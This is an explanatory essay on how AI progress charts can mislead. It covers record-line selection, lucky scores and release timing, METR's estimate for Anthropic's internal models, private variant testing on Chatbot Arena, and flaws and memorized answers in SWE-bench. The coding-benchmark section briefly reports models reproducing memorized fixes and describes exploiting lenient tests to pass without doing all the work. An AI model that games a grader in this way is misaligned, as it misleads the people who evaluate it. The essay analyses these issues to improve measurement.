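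Leaving out weaker models can have little effect on the measured pace. METR's comparison of its two task suites lists time horizons on the first suite for ten models released in 2025. Seven of them set a record, including Claude Opus 4.1, which held it for two days until GPT-5 came out. A line through those seven doubles every 147 days, and a line through all ten doubles every 150 days. The line through the record-setters is about 6% higher in mid-2025. But all ten were strong models. METR also tested weaker ones that year, such as gpt-oss-120b, and adding those would lower the second line and might change its slope.

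### More releases, higher records

Suppose AI isn't improving, and each new model's ability is a random draw from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. If companies release ten models a month, the record rises by about one standard deviation between the first month and the tenth, even though the typical model stays the same.

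After that the record rises much more slowly, taking 90 months to gain the next 0.7 standard deviations. So repeated draws from one bell curve produce a line that flattens, unlike the lines in the Epoch and METR charts.

A distribution with a longer upper tail, such as the exponential, could produce a straight line. The expected best of n draws from an exponential distribution is the mean times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or 2.9, 5.2 and 7.5 times the mean for 10, 100 and 1,000 draws. Each tenfold increase in releases adds about the same amount, so the record would rise steadily if the total number of releases grew by a constant percentage each year. But Epoch's September 2026 data cover only 230 models, so the total could have grown tenfold only a little more than twice, even starting from a single model.

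Now suppose the technology does improve, and companies release ten models every year. Each year's best is still about 1.5 standard deviations above that year's average, so the record line is higher than the average line but has the same slope. The two slopes differ only if the number of models or their spread changes. With a standard deviation of 5 index points, going from 10 models a year to 100 over five years would add 4.8 points to the yearly best, or about one point a year. That is small compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for reasoning models, but less so compared with the 6 points for the older kind. Widening the standard deviation from 5 points to 8, with ten models a year throughout, would have nearly the same effect.

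In these examples the best model really is better. The extra rise is an artifact only if someone uses the record line to measure how fast the typical model, or the underlying technology, is improving.

### Lucky scores

Scores also contain measurement error, and choosing the highest score favours models whose errors happened to be positive. Suppose real abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points and errors have a standard deviation of 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, because 4² + 3² = 5². The best of ten measured scores is on average 7.7 points above the mean, and error accounts for 9/25 of that lead, or 2.8 points. If testers ran the top model again, its score would drop by that amount on average. With 100 models, the average drop would be 4.5 points. A developer that tests several private versions and publishes only the best score gets the same kind of boost.

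If the number of competing models and the size of the errors stay constant, every record is too high by the same amount and the slope is unaffected. Larger errors for recent models make the line too steep, while larger errors for early models make it too shallow. METR's confidence interval spans about two doublings for GPT-4, 1.4 for o3 and nearly four for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that records inflated by measurement error are most likely among recent models.

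An error can change which of two models scores higher only if it affects them differently. If METR's suite contains unusually easy long tasks, all the strong models score higher. METR's intervals cover variation in both the choice of tasks and the results of repeated runs, so they overstate how much luck could affect a comparison between two models on the same tasks.

The margins between records can be tiny. On Epoch AI's index, the next three models to set a record after GPT-4 were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which beat the previous record by 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2 points. The 90% intervals for all four models are 6 to 9 points wide. Luck could easily have determined which of them appear on the record line, but it matters much less for the far larger rise since then.

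An analyst can remove some of this bias by using half the test runs to pick the record-setters and the other half to plot them. METR runs each task six times, so it could pick the record-setters using three runs and plot their scores from the other three. A model that got lucky in the first half would be no more likely than any other to get lucky in the second. Splitting the runs wouldn't help if a model suits the particular tasks in the suite unusually well, because both halves use the same tasks.

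### Release dates

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year. If the company always releases its models six months late, the public trend line has the right slope but is six months behind. If the delay grows from nothing to six months over two years, the company releases only 18 months' worth of progress in that time, so the public line rises by 21 points instead of 28, or 10.5 points a year. A shrinking delay would make the public line steeper than the internal one.

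Release timing has a much larger effect on measures based on rank, which count one big launch as one step and a hundred small upgrades as a hundred steps. In Lewis's version of that example, from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Anthropic has a far stronger model, "Claude Cthulhu", after every other company has given up. The same advance would look like a slowdown if Anthropic released it all at once, or an unprecedented burst if Anthropic released it as many small upgrades.

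On an index, both versions of the example end at the same score, but a line fitted to releases gives each release equal weight. Suppose capability rises by 4 points in one year and 12 in the next. With one release at the start, one after a year and one after two years, the fitted pace is 8 points a year. If the company splits the second year's gain into twelve monthly releases, the fitted pace rises to 8.7, because most of the releases now come from the faster year.

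### Which models get onto the chart

METR's trend used 17 of the 33 models it had measured on suite 1.0, and 11 of the 14 on suite 1.1. METR didn't re-test models that were no longer public, or GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It also skipped models that had been so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend. Skipping them makes sense when the trend runs only through the best models, but it means the new suite can't show whether weaker models were improving at the same pace as the best ones.

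METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, gives some priority to tests used in assessing the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. After its May 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no time horizons. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the next record looks like a bigger jump than it was. METR does publish every estimate it can stand behind once the model is public, so a disappointing result should appear as readily as an impressive one, provided METR ran the test.

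Epoch also evaluates the leading models first, so a trend line fitted to every model in its data still isn't based on a representative sample of released models.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the choice of models affects whether progress seems to have sped up. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed. The range of 1.3 to 3 given earlier is METR's overall judgment.

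Some of the points on the chart are models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to these models. An analyst can place an unreleased model on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. But if a chart dated public models by their launch and internal ones by staff access, the line would bend upwards where the internal models began, even if the pace of progress hadn't changed.

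The unreleased models matter mostly because they help distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above its earlier ones. Suppose that progress is a steady 15 points a year, that models come out evenly through the year, and that scores also jump once by 6 points halfway through. A line fitted to that year alone has a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the true pace before and after the jump. Telling the two apart requires looking at models that came after the jump. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

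The internal models' lead is too small to explain a doubling by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's internal "Model 2" scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI. Switching from public to internal models at the end of the chart would therefore add only a point or two to a year in which scores rose by nearly 30. Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI score understates Model 2's ability, since the model did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

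In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's assessment, had Claude redraw the chart in several ways, including with only public models and with only Opus models, Anthropic's largest family before Mythos. dprkay agrees that the full data rule out a jump alone, but finds that they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster pace starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model. Allowing for a jump therefore shrinks the acceleration but doesn't remove it. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

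With the Mythos models left out entirely, the line through the remaining models, mostly Opus, rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. If Anthropic's apparent acceleration came only from adding an exceptionally strong family at the top, removing that family should have made the line much flatter. But this pace can't last long, because the line would soon cross the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that Opus models were catching up, partly by learning from Mythos's outputs, and Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. Growth from catching up ends once the gap closes, so 34.8 points a year probably overestimates Anthropic's lasting pace.

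The result also depends on which companies are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers another possible explanation by splitting Epoch's public index by company. The 2024 acceleration in the record line was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. A record line can hide this pattern. Suppose one company's pace goes from 6 points a year to 12, and a rival's later goes from 7 to 14. As the lead changes, the record line can rise at 7, then 12, then 14 points a year.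 Each company doubled its pace once, but the record line shows a large increase followed by a small one.

This would help to explain the ratio of 1.4, because the record line for all developers was already rising quickly before October 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change was just the same boost from large-scale training in reasoning that OpenAI had got earlier, rather than the result of AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR based that figure on more than the chart, but outsiders can't settle what caused the change because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence. It seems fairly clear that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, but much less clear that the whole frontier has sped up by as much.

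### When to use a record line

Record lines are the right choice for many purposes. Someone who wants to know when any AI system will be able to find a serious security flaw needs to follow the strongest system, and a weak model released next month doesn't make that system less capable. But companies sometimes withdraw models, so the record on a chart may belong to a system that nobody outside the company can use any more. METR couldn't re-test some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

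Averages over all models can also mislead, because they shift when the mix of models changes. Suppose that every size of model improves by 10 points a year, and that small models score 20 points below large ones. If small models go from none of the releases to half of them over two years, the average gains only 10 points instead of 20, which is half the true pace. It is still useful to fit one line through the best models and another through all of them. If the lines have the same slope, as they nearly did for METR's ten models of 2025, choosing only the best probably didn't create the trend. If the slopes differ, the analyst has to find out whether the mix of models changed or the best ones improved faster than the rest.

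A series with a fixed cost or size can help with that, such as the best score available for a dollar per task, or the best model below a certain number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A record line also rises when companies build larger models or run them longer on each answer, and a fixed-cost series leaves out gains that need a bigger budget. If the fixed-cost series rose much more slowly than the record line, extra spending would explain a good part of the records. dprkay's Opus line is only roughly a fixed-size series, since Anthropic can change the size of a model and keep the name.

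Before they see the scores, analysts can also write down rules for which developers and kinds of model to include, how many results a model needs, whether unreleased models are eligible, and which date to use for them. An analyst who adds unreleased models to the recent end of a chart should look for comparable ones from earlier years, or at least show the trend line with and without the unreleased models.

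## Private testing and selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare answers from two AI models for free and vote for the better one. The votes feed a public ranking that companies and the press often cite. Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names and see the results before deciding what to release, so a chart of Arena ratings may show only the best of several attempts.

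### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, a research group started by several universities, launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in May 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer it, labelled A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

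A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports:

chance that model i beats model j = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ).

This is the logistic curve again, but the gap is now between two models instead of between a model and a benchmark. The leaderboard uses the strengths β that make the actual votes most likely, and converts each one to a rating of 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β. A model that leads another by g points should therefore win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)). For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the stronger model should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their battles. A lead of 20 points gives 53%.

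Ratings also contain sampling error. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The main study of private testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this. They combined records of about two million battles with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 developers.

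Those records leave out private tests because Arena removes them before publishing its data. To find them, the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. They traced 64 private models to ten developers and could not identify another 14. They attribute seven of the 64 to Amazon, ten to Google and 27 to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images.

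The attributions rely on the models' answers about their identity, which can be wrong. For example, some of Arena's experimental models said they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta gave an identifying answer four times or fewer, but 14 did so more than 20 times each. The count could be off by a few, and Arena did not dispute it in its reply to the study. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from the testing.

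A separate problem with Llama 4 was that the version Meta entered on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard separately. A chart that used the customized version's rating would show a model that people couldn't download.

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies got most of the data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. New models can appear very often. The day after its release, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers sampled. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives, and some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024,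 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a language model on mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. By Arena's formula, the difference between the first and the last corresponds to about 200 points. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over to that test. The models trained on Arena data may have become better at answering real users' questions, but the experiment can't separate this from learning to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

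### The best of several variants

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests N variants and publishes only the one with the highest rating. With 20 variants, the published rating was about 50 points above what a single submission would have got. (One summary in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.) They approximate the expected boost as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N),

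where σ_true is the spread in the variants' real quality and σ_noise is the sampling error. The last factor is too high when N is small. It is 2.1 for ten variants, while the exact figure is the 1.5 standard deviations given earlier for the best of ten draws.

In a test on the real Arena, two identical copies of a Cohere model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine others in between.

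### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and put the real boost at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the 50 variants are identical, so that only sampling error separates their scores, an exact calculation gives 14 points, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds. They disagree about variants that differ in quality. Arena argues that any larger boost must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This seems right for someone choosing a chatbot, but the number of attempts still matters when measuring progress, as it does for any trend line drawn through the best models.

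Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, and the 17-point gap between them is about what chance would produce. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher rating would still have gained four places by luck.

Arena also objected to the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. The current version of the paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%. Those add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

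In response to the charge of favouritism, Arena said any developer may submit as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and big companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The passage Willison (2024) quoted that April allows anonymous testing but doesn't mention testing several variants. Arena promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

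Arena objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so a 112% gain there doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena. That is correct, although ArenaHard comes from Arena itself and its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's rankings. Arena explained the unequal number of battles by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

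### Changes since 2025

Arena has adopted some of the study's recommendations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. In September 2025 it began labeling models it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though only 47 were officially listed as retired.

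By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also addressed the Llama 4 problem. If a model joins the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ.

Under Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The policy does not adopt Singh and colleagues' requests to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. It requires at least 20% of battles to be between two public models, so an unreleased model could appear in up to 80% of them.

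### What private testing does to a trend

Suppose a developer's typical model improves by 60 points a year, and each variant gets 1,000 votes, which gives its rating a standard error of 11 points. If the variants are equally good, the highest-rated of ten will look about 17 points better than it is. The table compares two releases, two years apart, measured against older models whose ratings are accurate.

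| Variants tested for each release | First rating | Second rating | Measured gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, then one | 1300 | 1420 | 60 |
| Ten, then ten | 1317 | 1437 | 60 |
| One, then ten | 1300 | 1437 | 68 |
| Ten, then one | 1317 | 1420 | 52 |

As with record lines, private testing leaves the slope unchanged if the practice stays constant, but a change in the practice makes progress look 14% too fast or too slow. Going from ten variants to 100 would add only another 11 points, so private testing could produce a jump or a few steep years, but not a long steep trend.

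If the variants' real quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will score about 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points come from real differences in quality and eight from luck. In the third row of the table, the measured gain would then be 78 points a year. An analyst who took that figure as how fast the underlying technology was improving would overestimate the rate by 30%.

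Private testing also changes the gaps between companies if only some of them do it. Suppose two companies have equally good models, but one publishes the best of ten variants while the other submits a single model. The first company would lead by 17 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%. Voters would hardly notice the difference, but it could move the company up several places on the leaderboard. If both companies tested ten variants, the boosts would cancel out.

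The boost from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena adds 9,000 votes after release to the 1,000 private ones, the boost falls from 17 points to less than two. A chart of launch-day ratings would therefore include the whole boost, while current ratings would include little of it for older models. But the newest models have the fewest new votes, so a chart of current ratings could still make the most recent part of the trend slightly too steep. Leaving out "preliminary" scores would reduce this error.

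Arena trends also depend on models that no longer take part. The site can compare a new model with a retired one only through other models that faced both, and the prompts change in the meantime. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models just before the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, which tend to involve longer and harder prompts. It corrected for two biases it found in these votes, but warned that scores might shift slightly.

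### The records an analyst would need

For each release, an analyst would need to know how many variants the developer tested, how many votes and what rating each one received, and which ones the developer withdrew and when. The dates of the private tests and of the release would show which votes came in before the developer chose which variant to release. The analyst would also need to confirm that the released model is the one Arena rated.

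Arena publishes a dated changelog of additions to the leaderboard, its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. That averages less than one such test per public model, but the average doesn't show whether a particular developer tested one variant or 27.

Without those records, an analyst can still estimate how many hidden variants a developer would need to have tested for luck to explain a published lead. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this from the size of the lead, its standard error and an assumption about how similar the hidden variants are. Similar variants tend to get the same questions right, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing as many independent ones.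 In their examples, 27 variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Arena, each variant faces different prompts and voters, so the chance errors in their ratings are probably closer to independent.

Most of the results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks. In 391 of 394 comparisons between a model and the one ranked just below it, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even if nobody had tested hidden variants. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tested as few as three variants.

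## Coding benchmarks that developers aim at

Besides choosing which private test results to publish, a developer can change the model, or the software around it, to score higher on a particular test. The best-documented case involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers used for about 18 months as the standard measure of how well AI models write software.

### From a fault report to a score

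OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's tasks, which come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. When someone reports a fault there, a programmer writes a fix, and the project's maintainers merge it or ask for changes. Each task uses a report that the maintainers of one of 12 Python projects had already resolved. One task is to change Django, a tool for building websites, so that it no longer searches its database when a login has no username.

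The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. A scoring program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change broke nothing else. The task counts as solved only if the changed code passes every test.

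SWE-bench came out in 2023, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI's safety rules depended on this kind of measurement, because a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "medium" level of risk from autonomous models. Other developers soon put their SWE-bench Verified scores in launch announcements too.

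Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. In Epoch AI's runs on a sample of 95 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) solved 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) solved 63. The best published score on the whole benchmark was 74.9% in about August 2025 and 80.9% six months later.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers stop too. It had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

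Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and that ceiling could explain much of the slowdown. On a logistic scale, going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 units if the maximum is 100%, but 1.25 units if it is 83.6%.

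But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. A model that has memorized the real fix can supply the expected name, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well.

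OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini reproduced details of one task when given only its ID. This is good evidence that at least some answers were in the training data. It doesn't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world skill therefore seems stronger than its evidence supports.

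OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a team of software engineers found 249.

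The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. About 69 of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. On at least 36 others, the model must have guessed what the tests required, reproduced a memorized answer, or faced a task that was less broken than the engineers thought.

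### What maintainers would accept

Code can pass every test and still be badly written. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review solutions by five AI models as they would any proposed change, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The solutions in the main comparison had all passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers accepted about a third to a half of them, depending on the model.

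The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would still reject about half of the passing AI solutions. Some rejected solutions had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the fault. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that this was the best the models could do.

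On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 points below the automatic ones. They also rose more slowly, by an estimated 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The estimated difference falls to 4.1 points a year when the comparison includes only record-setting models, and on one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

The slower rise in maintainer-based scores doesn't mean that passing solutions were getting worse. The automatic scores of the five models rise by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted 57% of passing solutions, roughly the study's adjusted average, the maintainer-based scores would have risen by about 16 points a year. That difference of 12 points a year is larger than the one METR measured.

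### Four ways to raise a score

Test questions in the training data usually shift scores once. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks unaided and remembers the answers to a random share L. Its score is

p + L(1 − p),

because remembering an answer helps only on tasks the model would otherwise fail. With L at 20%, a model that could solve 30% of the tasks scores 44%, and one that could solve 80% scores 84%. If both models have seen the answers, the measured gain is 40 points instead of 50, so the leak flattens the trend. If only the newer model has seen them, the gain is 54 points. A leak keeps steepening the trend only if each new model remembers enough additional answers.

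Training on similar tasks can steepen a trend for much longer. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts. Kwa points out in a note for METR that any task a program can grade can also be used for this training. A developer could turn thousands of other GitHub reports into practice tasks without using the 500 on the benchmark. The model would really get better at fixing reported faults, so the gain would be misleading only if someone treated it as progress in software work generally. The trend can also flatten when developers move their effort to another kind of task, even if the models keep improving at that kind of task.

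Developers and testers can also tune the agent software, which lets a model open files, run commands and try again after an error. Each upgrade tends to raise scores once. But if a chart keeps the old results for early models and uses the new software only for recent ones, the upgrade looks like faster progress by the models. Epoch AI says it significantly upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable. The effect could be large, since GPT-5 solved only 61 of the 95 sampled tasks (64%) with Epoch's older software, when the best published score on the full benchmark was already 74.9%. Repeated tuning could steepen a trend for several years, but the trend would flatten once there was little left to tune.

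The fourth way is to exploit the scorer by passing the tests without doing all the work. The possible gain depends on how many tasks have gaps in their tests. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro put the share of tasks with overly lenient tests at 4.1% and 9.4%. The trend would steepen while models learned to find the gaps and flatten once they had found them all. If testers then closed the gaps, scores would drop even if the models hadn't changed.

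### Fresh questions and private tasks

The main way to check for leaked answers is to write a second version of the benchmark, with new tasks of the same kind and difficulty that the models can't have seen. An early example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but many leading models dropped little or not at all.

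To correct a trend, an analyst needs results on the twin benchmark for several generations of models. If every model scores five points lower on the twin, the original slope is right. If the gap grows from zero to ten points over two years, the leak has added five points a year to the trend.

A twin benchmark is much less useful for detecting training on similar tasks, or agent software tuned to that kind of task, because either one raises both scores. Detecting them requires tasks of a different kind, but a lower score may then only mean that the new tasks are harder. SWE-Bench Pro has this problem as a check on SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are longer. OpenAI did find fewer leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

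In 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 34 have public descriptions and solutions, along with a request not to train on them. Barry's note for METR reports that leaving these out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

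The machine-learning research tasks behind that drop belong to a group of five called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the results are probably legitimate, because these tasks involve optimising a program, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of that type.

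The comparison can't settle this because all five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the tasks that could have leaked also removes a type of work, optimisation. A proper comparison would need new, private optimisation tasks. Until someone runs one, the size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on METR's chart is very uncertain. With all the tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon is 1.3 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's. With only the private ones, it is about 0.4 to 0.7 doublings longer, assuming that removing the public tasks changes Opus 4.5's estimate by no more than 10%.

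### Tasks from inside the companies

Even a private test consists of tasks that someone chose because a program could grade them. AI companies also have evidence from the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. But over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

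In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. Its main figure, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), was that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

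Naam used the two companies' data for the comparison mentioned earlier, which matched each company's data with its own models. The 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

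Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which don't involve Anthropic's models. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check its ratio.

Another objection is that the Epoch index, which Naam used for the extrapolation, may be a poor way to infer time horizons. Recently the index has risen by about 14 points a year while horizons have doubled about every four months, so one doubling corresponds to nearly five points. An error of five points would roughly double or halve the inferred horizon. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so to explain the whole ratio, the index would have to be off by about 24 points, which is more than it rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

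Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Some real requests may be beyond anyone, for example because the necessary data doesn't exist. If 20% of requests were like this, no model could reach 80% success on tasks of any length, however capable it was. Below 20%, METR's formula shows how much the impossible tasks would shorten a horizon, here with a slope of 0.86:

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
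|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 33 | 1.7 |

If 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible, that alone could produce the 33-fold gap. Comparing 50% horizons is much safer. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours. METR's 50% horizons are typically about five times its 80% horizons, which would make the extrapolated figure for OpenAI's model about 33 hours. The gap is then roughly 15-fold. This rough calculation suggests that impossible tasks explain a good part of Naam's ratio, but that a large gap remains.

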